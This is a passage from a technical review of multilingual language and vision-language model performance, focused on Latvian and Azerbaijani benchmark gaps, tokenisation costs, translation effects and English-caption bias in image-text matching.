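Two of these models, Qwen2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, are the backbones of Qwen2-VL 7B and Llama 3.2 11B, which were used in the tweet experiments. Rikters and Marrese-Taylor found both VLMs fairly insensitive to the language of the tweet, yet their backbones lose 22 and 24 points when the passage is in Latvian. Training with images can change a backbone, so the VLMs' Latvian may be somewhat better or worse than their backbones', but it is unlikely to be as good as their English.

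Translating the input with DeepL raised scores for models that did poorly in Latvian, including a 12-point gain for Qwen2 7B, but lowered them for every model that already scored above 85%. No model scored above 87% on the translated input, presumably because some translated questions no longer matched their passages or answers.

Kapočiūtė-Dzikienė, Bergmanis and Pinnis (2025), in *Localizing AI*, ran a similar test with English instructions and got similar results for Gemma 2 27B (94.3% in English, 91.4% in Latvian). The gap was larger for Llama 3.1 70B, which scored 94.7% in English and 78.3% in Latvian. Most of that gap came from quantisation, which means storing a model's weights with fewer bits so that it fits on cheaper hardware. Gemma 2 lost almost no accuracy when quantised, but going from 16 bits to 4 lowered Llama's score by 12 points in Latvian and only 1 in English, so Llama's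 gap at full precision would be about 5 points rather than 16.

Phi 3 14B scored about 89% in English and 0.2% in Latvian, far below chance. It often wrote a detailed reply instead of giving the number of the answer in the fixed format the prompt asked for.

### Questions that need outside knowledge

MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions on 57 subjects, and the model has to know the answers rather than find them in a passage, as in Belebele. *LAG-MMLU* (Etori, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses 500 of these questions, machine-translated into Latvian and corrected by a native speaker. The table shows accuracy in per cent, without worked examples or step-by-step reasoning in the prompt. The sampling error is about 3 points in English and 4 in Latvian.

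| Model | English | Latvian | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 87.6 | 70.7 | 16.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81.4 | 70.2 | 11.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 | 57.3 | 23.7 |
| Mistral Large | 80.0 | 49.3 | 30.7 |
| OpenAI o1 (closed) | 92.8 | 88.8 | 4.0 |

Mistral Large lost 11 points on Belebele and 31 here. The 70-billion-parameter Llama models lost 7 and 24. These models may follow a Latvian text reasonably well but have trouble retrieving what they learned in English when the question is in Latvian. The questions here are also harder and full of technical terms, which could produce the same pattern. Giving DeepSeek-V3 five examples and asking it to reason before answering cut its gap to 12 points, so at least some of the knowledge that seemed missing was already in the model.

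Translated American exam questions are an odd way to test a model's Latvian. One item in the set asks what kind of ocean Columbus sailed in 1492 according to the nursery rhyme, and the answer, "blue", only makes sense to someone who knows the English rhyme. Latvians wrote the country's high school exams for their own pupils, so the exams avoid this problem but have no English version to compare with. When Darģis and colleagues gave the exams to open models in 2024, several came close to GPT-4 on the comprehension tasks but were much weaker at writing a coherent analysis of a text.

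### How much bad translation adds to the gap

Skadiņa and colleagues measured the effect of translation errors on COPA, a test of everyday cause and effect in which a model chooses the more likely of two alternatives. They used BERT models, small text encoders that predate today's chatbots, and had a native speaker correct 260 machine-translated items.

| Model | Languages in training | Machine translation | Corrected by hand |
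|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 104 | 54.6% | 55.0% |
| LVBERT | Latvian | 60.4% | 61.5% |
| LitLat BERT | Latvian, Lithuanian, English | 58.5% | 62.7% |

On 260 items, these gains amount to one, three and eleven more correct answers. The best Latvian result after correction is still 8 points below the 70.6% that an English BERT model scores on the English original. Random guessing would score 50%.

Skadiņa and colleagues tested two closed models on MMLU. ChatGPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 52.6% on the uncorrected Latvian questions and about 70% in English, while Gemini 1.0 Pro averaged 58.7% and about 72%. They corrected only the sociology questions, after which Gemini's score on those questions rose from 81.8% to 90.9% and ChatGPT's from 78.8% to 81.8%. These percentages fit a test of 33 or 66 questions, so Gemini's 9-point gain represents at most six more correct answers.

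The larger samples suggest a smaller effect. On Belebele, the average Latvian score was 83% with the human translation, 82% with DeepL's and 79% with GPT-4o-mini's, compared with 93% in English. Etori and colleagues found leftover errors in about 6% of their questions, and estimate that these errors widened the gap by 2 points. In one question, the options "not wrong, wrong" had become "not wrong, not wrong". Poor translation seems to account for a few points of the measured gap, but not most of it.

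### Writing Latvian, and newer models

Models that read Latvian well can still write it badly. Kapočiūtė-Dzikienė and colleagues had native-speaking linguists mark the errors in models' answers to ten open questions. Llama 3.1 8B made 18.5 errors per 100 words, Llama 3.1 70B 11.3, Gemma 2 27B 6.0 and GPT-4o 2.5. Some of the words in the answers didn't exist. Multiple-choice tests won't reveal such errors in a VLM, but they will appear when it writes captions in Latvian.

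The newest results come from TildeOpen, an open 30-billion-parameter model from the Latvian company Tilde. Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026), in *TildeOpen LLM*, report that it makes fewer than one error per 100 words of Latvian, compared with three for EuroLLM 22B and almost ten for Gemma 2 27B. (Their editors also marked punctuation and style, which may be why Gemma 2 did worse than in the earlier study.) TildeOpen also leads on Belebele, with an average of 84.7% across languages against 79.5% for Gemma 2. But Gemma 2 is well ahead on translated MMLU questions, which test broad knowledge, with 69.3% against 59.9%.

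Comparable Latvian scores are hard to find for newer open model families such as Gemma 3 and Qwen3. For the largest open models, the closest evidence is from Estonia. In *Estonian Native Large Language Model Benchmark* (2025), which covers 26 instruction-tuned models, the leading commercial models are consistently ahead, but large open models such as Kimi-K2 are competitive on several tasks.

### How a tokeniser learns its pieces

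Most current tokenisers have a fixed vocabulary of tokens, which they learn by byte-pair encoding:

1. Split a large training text into single bytes or characters.
2. Count how often each pair of neighbouring pieces occurs.
3. Join the most frequent pair everywhere it occurs, and add the joined piece to the vocabulary.
4. Count again and repeat until the vocabulary reaches its planned size.

The tokeniser stores these merges in order and applies them in the same order to any new text.

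An invented training text contains "eat" 100 times, "eats" 50 times and the Latvian *ēd* ("eat" or "eats") 3 times. The pair e+a occurs 150 times, so it is merged first, followed by ea+t, also with 150, and eat+s with 50. If the vocabulary has room for only three merges, both English words become single tokens, while *ēd* stays in bytes because it needs two more merges. Real vocabularies have room for 100,000 tokens or more, but frequency still determines the order of merges. HPLT v2 has 830 times as many English words as Latvian ones, and Latvian nouns take many endings, which divides each noun's count among several forms. The merges needed for most Latvian words therefore come late in the order.

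Merge order can also prevent a tokeniser from producing a whole word that is in its vocabulary. *To Each Language Its Tokenizer* (Signe, Pilchen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the Finnish word *aikaisemmin* ("earlier"). If a developer adds Finnish merges after a set of English ones, the English merges e+m and m+in apply first and break up the word in the wrong places, so the tokeniser never produces it whole.

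Tokenisers that start from characters need a way to handle characters missing from their vocabulary. Older ones replaced these with a single "unknown" token, which lost the original characters. With byte fallback, the tokeniser instead writes each missing character as the bytes that computers use to store it. There are only 256 possible bytes, so a vocabulary that includes them all can represent any text. Tokenisers that start from bytes can do this without a fallback.

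In UTF-8, the standard encoding, a plain Latin letter takes one byte and ē takes two, with the values 196 and 147. The tweet *Brokastis ēd! Nu ēd, ēd!!!* has 26 characters, three of them ē, so it takes 29 bytes. Its English translation, "Eat breakfast! Well, eat, eat!!!", takes 32. The Latvian is slightly shorter before the tokeniser merges any bytes. If it ends up with more tokens than the English, that is because fewer of the learned merges apply to it.

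### Latvian token counts

The usual measure of splitting is fertility:

fertility = number of tokens in a text / number of words in the text

The tweet has five words. Its fertility would be 29 / 5 = 5.8 at one token per byte, the worst case, and 8 / 5 = 1.6 if every word and every run of punctuation were one token.

Fertility is awkward for comparing languages because one Latvian or Finnish word often expresses what takes several words in English. Tilde's *Tokenizer Bench* therefore recommends comparing total token counts for the same text in each language rather than aiming for equal fertility. It still treats an average fertility above 2 as excessive. Signe and colleagues instead divide a tokeniser's token count on Flores sentences by that of a reference tokeniser with a 24,000-token vocabulary, trained only on the language in question. A value of 2 means the tokeniser uses twice as many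 tokens as the reference.

| Tokeniser | Vocabulary | English | German | Czech | Latvian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 128,000 | 0.98 | 1.35 | 1.36 | 2.10 |
| Qwen3 | 152,000 | 0.96 | 1.32 | 1.86 | 2.08 |
| Gemma 3 | 262,000 | 0.98 | 1.13 | 1.38 | 1.72 |
| TinyAya | 261,000 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.45 |
| NLLB (a translation model) | 256,000 | 1.14 | 1.28 | 1.32 | 1.27 |

Under Llama 3, Latvian has the highest value of the 21 official EU languages that Signe and colleagues compare. These figures are probably close to the ratio of Latvian to English tokens, though they are not the same measure. For the European languages where they report tokens per character, the dedicated tokenisers all use between 0.21 and 0.24. If Latvian is similar, Llama 3 needs about twice as many tokens per character for Latvian as for English.

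For TildeOpen, Bergmanis and colleagues repeatedly adjusted each language's share of the tokeniser's training text until translations of the same sentences had similar numbers of tokens in 17 languages, including Latvian. Tilde reports that the tokeniser is 41% more efficient than Llama 3's in Latvian.

### What the extra tokens cost

People who pay for a model by the token pay more for the same content in a language that the tokeniser splits into more tokens. *The Tokenizer Tax Across 25 European Languages* (2026) cites earlier work in which token counts for the same text differed by a factor of up to 15 and prices by a factor of ten. For Latvian, the factor is closer to two. Users who run a model themselves need more time and memory. Gemma 3's tokeniser needs 1.61 times as many tokens for Telugu as a dedicated tokeniser, and Signe and colleagues found that processing takes 1.73 times as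 long in a 30-billion-parameter model. Latvian needs 1.72 times as many tokens, so its processing should slow down about as much. More tokens also fill up the context window, the maximum length of text a model can handle at once.

This hardly matters for a generative VLM answering a short question, because the image may take up a few hundred positions in the sequence, and doubling a 15-token question adds only 15 more.

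Dual encoders have much tighter limits, at 77 tokens for CLIP and 64 for SigLIP 2. If Latvian needs twice as many tokens as English, a caption that takes 35 tokens in English would take 70 in Latvian, and SigLIP 2 would not receive the end of it. This affects only long captions. The breakfast tweet is 29 bytes long, so any byte-based tokeniser would turn it into at most 29 tokens, plus one or two markers.

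The more serious worry is that splitting words into short fragments makes their meaning harder to learn. A token that stands for a whole word or a common ending has its own vector, which training adjusts each time the token appears. Fragments of two or three letters turn up in many unrelated words and languages, so the model has to derive a word's meaning from the combination. It can learn to do this, but that takes examples, and a low-resource language has few.

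### Does splitting cause the gap?

Languages with more tokens per word tend to have lower scores on both image and text tasks. *LAMB* (2026), a study of Latin models, finds a correlation of −0.94 between tokens per word and part-of-speech tagging accuracy across 12 tokenisers. It also warns that part of this correlation may come from the training text, because a model trained on little Latin usually has a tokeniser trained on little Latin. The LAMB model, whose tokeniser and training text come from different sources, uses the most tokens per word of the Latin-only models but still outscores the others.

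The same problem affects an argument that Kapočiūtė-Dzikienė and colleagues make about the Baltic languages. Llama 3.1 8B scored 74% on Belebele in Czech and 58% in Latvian. Czech is also heavily inflected, so they attribute the difference to the amount of training data rather than to grammar. But Llama 3's tokeniser handles Czech much better than Latvian (1.36 against 2.10), so the comparison can't separate the effect of training data from that of tokenisation.

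The three Llama 3.1 models share one tokeniser, so they receive exactly the same Latvian tokens, yet the smallest scores 63% on Belebele in Latvian and the largest 92%. Splitting Latvian words into many tokens may make the language harder to learn, and may affect small models more, but it doesn't prevent a model from reading Latvian well.

The direct test is to train models that differ only in their tokeniser. *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (2026) reports such an experiment on Nepali, using small models of 268 million parameters. It measures bits per byte, the average number of bits a model needs to encode each byte of unseen text. Lower is better, and dividing by bytes rather than tokens keeps the comparison fair. Correcting a faulty rule for splitting Nepali lowered the figure by 4.4%, from 0.408 to 0.390. However, both models trained on the same number of tokens, and the corrected tokeniser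 fitted more text into them, so some of the gain may come from training on more text.

Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026), in *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*, did this on a much larger scale, with 54 tokenisers and models of 1.27 billion parameters trained on text in 31 languages. The choice of tokeniser affected every language and generally mattered more for those with less training text. Leaving a language out of the tokeniser's training text made the model worse at that language in all 31 cases, which is good evidence that tokenisation has an effect of its own. But giving languages with less text a larger share of the tokeniser's training text, up to an equal share for all, made the models worse at those languages, especially when the training text contained repeats.

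Signe and colleagues also trained models with different tokenisers, using either one large shared vocabulary or a separate small one for each language. On multiple-choice tests, the two 2.5-billion-parameter models scored within about a point of each other in each of the seven languages reported. The shared vocabulary was built for just 21 European languages, so it split all of them efficiently. The experiment therefore suggests that improving an already decent tokeniser gains little, but it doesn't show what happens when a tokeniser splits words as much as Llama 3's does. *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026) reviews earlier work, with mixed results. In some controlled studies, shorter token sequences went with better performance, mainly for small models and writing tasks, while in others they made no difference.

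Bergmanis and colleagues credit TildeOpen's results to the way they sampled the training data. They repeated the Latvian text 2.35 times on average, which gave 22.9 billion tokens. English still had 397 billion, about 17 times as many. They also began and ended training with equal amounts of each language. Because they changed the data and adopted an even tokeniser at the same time, TildeOpen's good Latvian doesn't show how much each contributed.

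## The same photographs captioned in fourteen languages

Text benchmarks measure how well a model reads a language, but a VLM also has to connect the text to a picture. MultiInpaintCOCO, built by Manea and colleagues, tests this with the same photographs captioned in 14 languages: Arabic, Azerbaijani, Czech, English, German, Greek, Hindi, Italian, Japanese, Romanian, Russian, Slovak, Ukrainian and Vietnamese. Azerbaijani has the least web text of the 14, and 11 of the 12 models tested score lowest in it. The twelfth scores almost the same in Azerbaijani as in English.

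### Two photographs with one difference

Each item consists of two photographs and two captions. The first photograph and its caption come from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. The second photograph is an edited version of the first, which Rösch, Oswald and colleagues made for an earlier, English-only benchmark in *Enhancing Conceptual Understanding in Multimodal Contrastive Learning through Hard Negative Samples* (2024). An annotator named the thing to change, such as "fire hydrant", and a model marked it in the photograph. The annotator then described the replacement, such as "yellow fire hydrant", and an image generator produced three versions of the marked area. If one looked good enough, the annotator wrote a caption for it. The rest of the photograph stayed the same, so a model being tested cannot pick the right caption from the general scene.

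Of the 1,260 items in the English benchmark, the edit changes an object in 452, a colour in 465 and a size in 343. The original CLIP matched both captions to the right photographs in 78% of the object items and 62% of the colour items, but only 26% of the size items, where guessing would give 25%. Some of the errors on MultiInpaintCOCO are therefore probably failures of vision that occur in every language.

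Manea and colleagues removed items with visible editing flaws or changes too subtle to need a new caption, which left 953. They had the captions machine-translated and then corrected by native speakers, but didn't measure the quality of the result. Nine of the 13 translators reported spending six hours on the 1,906 captions, or about 11 seconds each. (The researchers had told them to expect six hours, so the reports may not be exact.)

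Because the photographs are the same in every language, the benchmark can measure the effect of language. But they come from COCO, which mostly shows scenes from North America, so a model that did well on the Azerbaijani captions might still not recognise a dish from Baku.

### Eight comparisons for one item

In one item, a man is feeding an elephant over a fence. In the edited photograph, he is feeding a giraffe. A generative VLM has to answer eight questions about this item:

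| Given | First option | Second option | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elephant photograph | Elephant caption | Giraffe caption | First |
| Elephant photograph | Giraffe caption | Elephant caption | Second |
| Giraffe photograph | Elephant caption | Giraffe caption | Second |
| Giraffe photograph | Giraffe caption | Elephant caption | First |
| Elephant caption | Elephant photograph | Giraffe photograph | First |
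| Elephant caption | Giraffe photograph | Elephant photograph | Second |
| Giraffe caption | Elephant photograph | Giraffe photograph | Second |
| Giraffe caption | Giraffe photograph | Elephant photograph | First |

Strict accuracy is the percentage of the 953 items for which the model gets all eight answers right. Each question is asked with its options in both orders, so a model that always picks the first option scores zero.

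The order makes no difference to a dual encoder, so it only has to get four comparisons right. It succeeds if each true pairing (elephant with elephant, giraffe with giraffe) has a higher cosine similarity than either false one.

This makes a dual encoder more likely to pass the test by luck. If its four similarities were random numbers, the two true pairings would be the top two in one item in six, or 17%. A generative model that tossed a coin for each answer would get all eight right in one item in 256. Scores for the two kinds of model are therefore not strictly comparable, especially when they are low.

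### English against Azerbaijani

The table gives strict accuracy in per cent for seven of the 12 models and six of the 14 languages. The first four models are generative and the other three are dual encoders. The sampling error is about 3 points either way.

| Model | English | German | Japanese | Hindi | Slovak | Azerbaijani | Gap, English to Azerbaijani |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 72.3 | 70.0 | 68.6 | 69.5 | 62.3 | 50.4 | 21.9 |
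| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 71.4 | 69.0 | 60.7 | 52.8 | 54.4 | 33.5 | 37.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 56.9 | 58.1 | 51.0 | 52.3 | 47.2 | 42.5 | 14.4 |
| Aya Vision 8B | 49.6 | 41.0 | 33.5 | 30.1 | 22.5 | 12.5 | 37.1 |
| SigLIP 2 SO400M | 70.5 | 70.5 | 51.1 | 61.1 | 65.9 | 42.7 | 27.8 |
| NLLB-SigLIP Large | 69.9 | 59.9 | 65.6 | 69.8 | 57.3 | 44.3 | 25.6 |
| MEXMA-SigLIP2 | 67.8 | 68.7 | 64.2 | 68.4 | 67.1 | 65.7 | 2.1 |

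Gemma 3 has the smallest gap of the four generative models, but Qwen3-VL scores 8 points higher in Azerbaijani. Qwen3-VL's gap is larger only because it is 15 points better in English. Gemma's weakness in English comes mostly from the questions with two photographs, where it gets 61% of items right in English and 66% in Russian. When it chooses between captions, it does best in English.

The two Qwen models are almost equal in English, but the newer one is 17 points better in both Azerbaijani and Hindi. The language gap can evidently shrink a lot in one generation with little change in the English score.

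Aya Vision's training data covers 23 languages, including all of the 14 except Azerbaijani and Slovak. The model scores lowest in those two. It scores higher in Slovak than in Azerbaijani, perhaps because Slovak is close to Czech, which was in the training data.

Jina VL, the smallest generative model, scores 1.9% in English because it almost never gets the two-photograph questions right, so its 0.2% in Azerbaijani can't be used to judge how well it handles that language. Most of the models in the tweet experiments have the same problem.

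All these tests used English instructions, which could have favoured the English captions. Manea and colleagues repeated the test on the generative models with French instructions. Scores were generally lower, but the gap between English and Azerbaijani captions remained. It grew from 14 to 23 points for Gemma 3 and from 22 to 27 for Qwen3-VL, and shrank from 38 to 33 for Qwen2.5-VL and from 37 to 20 for Aya Vision. English instructions therefore can't be the main cause of the gap. A real user would probably write the instructions in Azerbaijani too, but the researchers did not test that.

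### Why MEXMA-SigLIP2 does as well in Azerbaijani

visheratin, a developer on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, made MEXMA-SigLIP2 by joining a multilingual text encoder called MEXMA to an image encoder from SigLIP 2. The image encoder has 428 million parameters, the same number as the one in SigLIP 2 SO400M, so the two models differ mainly in their text encoders, though MEXMA-SigLIP2 also takes larger pictures (512 pixels wide instead of 256). MEXMA-SigLIP2 scores 3 points lower than SigLIP 2 SO400M with English captions, but 13 points higher with Japanese captions and 23 points higher with Azerbaijani ones.

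SigLIP 2's image encoder must therefore capture enough detail to tell most of the photographs apart. SigLIP 2 fails in Azerbaijani because its text encoder doesn't turn the caption into a vector close enough to the vector of the right photograph.

MEXMA-SigLIP2's score also makes it unlikely that bad translation explains the gap, because it would lose points too if many of the Azerbaijani captions were wrong. Unusual wording could still lower some models' scores more than others', and even careful translators word things differently. When reviewers corrected 100 captions machine-translated into Romanian for *PaMuk-Bench*, two reviewers produced identical text only 42% of the time on average, although the meanings were almost the same.

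Janeiro, Piwowarski and colleagues (2024) describe the text encoder's training in *MEXMA*. Each training example was an English sentence and its translation into one of 80 other languages. They hid 40% of the tokens in one sentence, and the model had to fill them in with the help of the other sentence's vector, which was useful only if it carried the meaning across languages. A second objective pulled the two sentences' vectors together. The researchers aimed for 15 to 25 million pairs per language, adding automatically collected pairs where there were too few and capping languages with more. By contrast, SigLIP 2's training data were 90% English.

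This training uses no images, so MEXMA-SigLIP2's results suggest that translated sentences can make up for much of a language's shortage of captioned photographs, although the training that joined the two encoders may also have contributed.

A model can support a language and still perform poorly in it. According to visheratin's *nllb-clip-large-siglip*, NLLB-SigLIP takes its text encoder from a translation model and supports 201 languages. Yet it scores only 44% in Azerbaijani, and its score drops 10 points from English to German, even though German has plenty of training data. NLLB-SigLIP and MEXMA differ in too many ways for their scores to show why MEXMA works better.

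Latvian may not benefit from MEXMA-SigLIP2 at all. Janeiro and colleagues list Azerbaijani and Estonian among MEXMA's training languages, but not Latvian or Lithuanian. Latvian is also missing from the language list in visheratin's *mexma-siglip*, which describes an earlier version. Adding it seems possible, since Janeiro and colleagues also ran experiments with 90 languages, including Latvian and Lithuanian.

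### Which properties of a language go with higher scores

Manea and colleagues looked for properties that distinguish the languages with high scores from those with low ones. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which compares two rankings of the same languages:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of languages and d is the difference between a language's positions in the two rankings. The result is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated.

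English ranks first in both web text and Qwen3-VL's scores, and Azerbaijani ranks last in both, so d is 0 for each. Greek ranks ninth in web text but ties for second in score (rank 2.5), so its d is 6.5. The squared differences for all 14 languages add up to 134, which gives ρ = 1 − 804 / 2,730 = .71.

Averaged over the 12 models, the published correlations are .56 for the amount of FineWeb2 web text, .53 for the number of Wikipedia articles, .46 for linguistic similarity to English and .30 for token count. For token count, a positive correlation means that languages with fewer tokens score higher. The resource tiers of Joshi and colleagues average only .34. For the generative models, the published figures match scores from the test with French instructions. Using scores from the main test instead raises the first four averages to about .62, .56, .48 and .32, without changing their order.

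These correlations are weak evidence because each rests on only 14 languages. With so few, a correlation has to exceed about .54 to be distinguishable from chance, and a difference such as .56 against .53 is not meaningful. The correlations also depend heavily on the languages at the bottom. Without Azerbaijani and Slovak, Qwen3-VL's correlation with web text falls from .71 to .53. The properties also overlap, since a language with a lot of web text usually has a large Wikipedia.

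A much larger sample supports the link with resources. Schmidt and colleagues sorted the 205 languages of their topic-matching benchmark into tiers, based largely on the size of each language's Wikipedia. The table shows Qwen2-VL 7B's accuracy when the answer options are photographs and when they are topic names, with chance at 25%.

| Languages | Choosing a photograph | Choosing a topic name |
|---|---|---|
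| English | 71.7% | 89.1% |
| Highest tier (26 languages) | 65.5% | 84.1% |
| Second tier (32) | 64.4% | 84.1% |
| Third tier (96) | 50.3% | 67.8% |
| Lowest tier (51) | 43.5% | 59.1% |

Scores hardly differ between the top two tiers but drop sharply below them. On a scale where chance is 0, the model's score in the lowest tier is 53% of its English score when it works with text alone, but only 40% when it has to choose a photograph. Poor reading seems to explain most of the loss, and connecting the text to a picture adds to it.

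Training experiments are better evidence of a cause than correlations are. *PaMuk-Bench* has 10,200 English prompts, nearly all COCO captions, with translations into six languages. It found that zero-shot models generally did significantly worse in the other languages than in English, and that further training on the benchmark's own tasks removed most of the difference. This is consistent with a shortage of suitable training data causing the gap.

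But the amount of text in a language doesn't fully explain the scores. Japanese and German each have about 1,650 gigabytes of text in FineWeb2, yet SigLIP 2 SO400M scores 19 points lower in Japanese. The other three SigLIP 2 models that Manea and colleagues tested have the same weakness, while Qwen3-VL is almost as good in Japanese as in German. The cause is presumably in SigLIP 2's training or design, but the scores don't show which part is responsible.

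Token counts predict scores even less well. Manea and colleagues say that the Qwen tokeniser splits Greek and Hindi into 2.8 times as many tokens as English, and that the models handle both languages about as well as the others. In their own counts the ratio is more than four, with an average caption taking 11.5 tokens in English, 50.9 in Greek and 49.0 in Hindi. Qwen3-VL still scores 70.5% in Greek and 69.5% in Hindi, within 3 points of English, but it scores 50.4% in Azerbaijani, where a caption takes only 22 tokens.

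Qwen2.5-VL has the same token counts as the newer model in every language but does much worse in Greek and Hindi, scoring 14 and 19 points lower than in English. Splitting words into many tokens may have made these languages harder for the older model to learn. If so, the newer one has overcome the problem without a better tokeniser. SigLIP 2's limit of 64 tokens cuts off at most four captions in any language, so overlong captions are not the problem, at least for that model.

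Based on the amount of web text alone, Latvian should score between Azerbaijani and Slovak. FineWeb2 has 5.37 billion Latvian words, or roughly 40 gigabytes at 7 or 8 bytes per word including the space, compared with 29 gigabytes for Azerbaijani and 92 for Slovak. That would put Qwen3-VL's Latvian score between 50% and 62%. But Hindi scores almost as high as English with only 130 gigabytes, so this estimate could easily be off by 10 points.

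### A right caption against a wrong English one

In the first experiment, both captions were in the same language. In a second, Manea and colleagues gave the models one photograph and two captions in different languages, only one of which was correct. For example, a model might see the elephant photograph with a correct Azerbaijani caption and an English caption about a giraffe.

To measure bias between two languages x and y, they counted errors in both directions:

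M(x, y) = the number of times the model picks the wrong caption in y over the right one in x

bias towards x = (M(y, x) − M(x, y)) / number of items

A model that made its mistakes at random would have a bias near zero. Suppose that over the 953 items, a model picks a wrong English caption over a right Azerbaijani one 300 times, and makes the opposite mistake 71 times. Its bias towards English is 229 / 953 = .24, or 24 more errors favoring English than favoring Azerbaijani per 100 items.

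That is the average for English against Azerbaijani across the 12 models. The table gives the average bias for several languages in errors per 100 items. A minus sign means the models tend to pick the other language.

| Language | Against English | Average against all 13 other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Azerbaijani | −24 | −19 |
| Slovak | −15 | −6 |
| Czech | −13 | −4 |
| German | −9 | +1 |
| Japanese | −8 | +1 |
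| Greek | −6 | +3 |
| Hindi | −5 | +3 |
| Russian | −5 | +3 |

The models prefer every other language to Azerbaijani, including Slovak, so most of its 24-point bias towards English is not due to a special preference for English. German shows such a preference more clearly, because the models favor it and the other languages about equally on average but prefer English to it. One unusual model, NLLB-SigLIP Base, inflates some of these figures, with a bias towards English of 29 points against German and 48 against Slovak. Without it, the averages for those two languages would fall to about 7 and 12.

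A model can favour English simply because it is weak in the other language. The two captions in the elephant item differ in only one word. If the model can't interpret the Azerbaijani word for elephant, it may choose the wrong English caption, which still matches the man, the feeding and the fence. When the English caption is the right one, the model can interpret all of it, and nothing makes the Azerbaijani caption a better match.

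Languages that a model handles well are therefore more revealing. Gemma 3 gets 73% of items right when both captions are in Greek, close to its 77% in English. But when one caption is in Greek and the other in English, it tends to choose the English one. It has the strongest bias towards English of the 12 models, and also tends to reject captions in Arabic, Hindi, Japanese, Ukrainian and Azerbaijani. All of these except Azerbaijani use non-Latin scripts.

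Qwen3-VL has almost no bias for or against any of the 14 languages, even though it is clearly weaker in Azerbaijani than in English. A model can therefore be weak in a language without being biased against it. Within single languages, Gemma 3 and Qwen3-VL average 73% and 78% when choosing between captions, and 55% and 67% on strict accuracy. Manea and colleagues describe the two models' accuracy as similar, which is roughly true of the first measure but not the second. Qwen3-VL's greater skill may therefore explain part of the difference in bias.

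Dual encoders are generally less biased towards English. The largest SigLIP 2 model favours English over Azerbaijani by 13 errors per 100 items, but it favours Czech and German over Azerbaijani by about as much. Manea and colleagues suggest that generative models prefer English because their backbones learn mostly from English text before they are trained with images.

Search systems for text have a related bias. *Understanding and Mitigating Language Bias in Multilingual RAG* (2026) found that rerankers, the models that rank search results by relevance, systematically favoured documents in English and in the language of the question.

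VLMs' bias toward English captions matters mainly when the wrong caption nearly fits the photograph. When Manea and colleagues replaced the wrong caption with one from an unrelated photograph, the models picked the right caption 98% of the time on average, and English's advantage over Azerbaijani shrank from 24 errors per 100 items to 3. Across all the models and languages, the models chose the wrong English caption 161 times on an item that contrasts a "small" bird with a "tiny" one, but only 13 times on the elephant and the giraffe.

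## Where captions in low-resource languages go wrong inside the text encoder

SigLIP 2 does badly on Azerbaijani captions because of its text encoder, and dual encoders have a similar weakness in Latvian. *Babel-ImageNet* (Geigle, Timofte and Glavaš, 2023) measured the Latvian weakness by having models sort photographs into classes with Latvian names. Experiments from August 2026 on other languages suggest that the text encoder fails while it gathers the meaning of a caption's words into a single state, rather than in the last steps that turn this state into a vector.

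### Photographs with Latvian labels

ImageNet is a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes with English names. Many of these short names are ambiguous, so machine translation handles them badly. "Walking stick", for example, is a class of insects. Geigle and colleagues looked up each class in BabelNet, a network that links the words for one concept across languages, and found labels in 100 languages. They left out any word identical to the English one, since a model could recognise it without knowing the other language, and dropped any class left without a label. In Latvian, 392 of the 1,000 classes remained. About 5% of the labels were wrong in the seven languages they checked, which didn't include Latvian.

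They put each label into 80 machine-translated phrases such as "a photo of a ...", averaged the 80 text vectors, and compared the result with the photograph's vector. They did not adjust for grammar, although a Latvian noun would change its ending in many of these phrases. The table gives accuracy in per cent for six of the models.

| Model | English (1,000 classes) | Latvian (392 classes) |
|---|---|---|
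| mSigLIP (multilingual forerunner of SigLIP 2) | 75.1 | 56.7 |
| OpenCLIP H-14 | 77.0 | 47.3 |
| NLLB-SigLIP Large | 52.0 | 41.0 |
| M-CLIP L-14 | 52.3 | 37.1 |
| AltCLIP | 73.4 | 21.4 |
| CLIP (the original, trained on English) | 63.4 | 7.7 |

A model's accuracy in English poorly predicts its accuracy in Latvian. AltCLIP, trained for nine languages, nearly matches mSigLIP in English but scores 35 points below it in Latvian.

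The real gaps are wider than those in the table, because choosing among 392 classes is easier than choosing among 1,000. When Geigle and colleagues cut the test to 100 classes in every language, the gap between mSigLIP's scores in English and in the group of languages that includes Latvian grew from 27 to 34 points.

Babel-ImageNet uses single words in stock phrases, but across models and languages, accuracy on it correlates at between 0.66 and 0.75 with success at finding the right photograph for a full caption.

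### A match in the wrong part of the picture

The image vector doesn't depend on the language of the label, so the difference between English and Latvian must come from the text encoder or from errors in the labels. *Language-Conditioned Visual Grounding with CLIP Multilingual* (de Curtò, Liz and de Zarzà, 2026) tested how a weak text encoder affects the match between text and image by comparing words with small regions of a picture instead of the whole picture. The study used 210 street photographs, 11 nouns such as "car" and "bicycle", and two OpenCLIP models, the larger of which is the H-14 in the table above. For each noun in 13 languages, it marked the regions whose vectors were most similar to the word's vector, then measured how much these regions overlapped with those for the English word.

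The overlap with the English result, on a scale from 0 to 1, was lower for Arabic, Basque and Luxembourgish than for the better-resourced languages, by 0.114 with the smaller model and 0.143 with the larger one. Yet with the larger model, the best-matching spot in a picture scored on average 94% as high as it did for the English word. The model found a strong match, but often in a different place, so a search engine that discards weak matches would not catch many of these errors. The measure treats the English result as the standard, but the model may sometimes have picked out the wrong region for the English word too.

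### The retrieval test

Han, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Multilingual Vision-Language Encoders Fail on Low-Resource Languages?*, went inside the text encoders of two open models, SigLIP 2 SO400M and Meta's MetaCLIP-2. Their main test uses 1,000 photographs from XM3600 with captions in 11 languages. For each photograph, the model ranks all 1,000 captions in one language by similarity. Recall@1 is the percentage of photographs whose own caption comes first:

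Recall@1 = 100 × (photographs whose own caption ranks first) / (all photographs)

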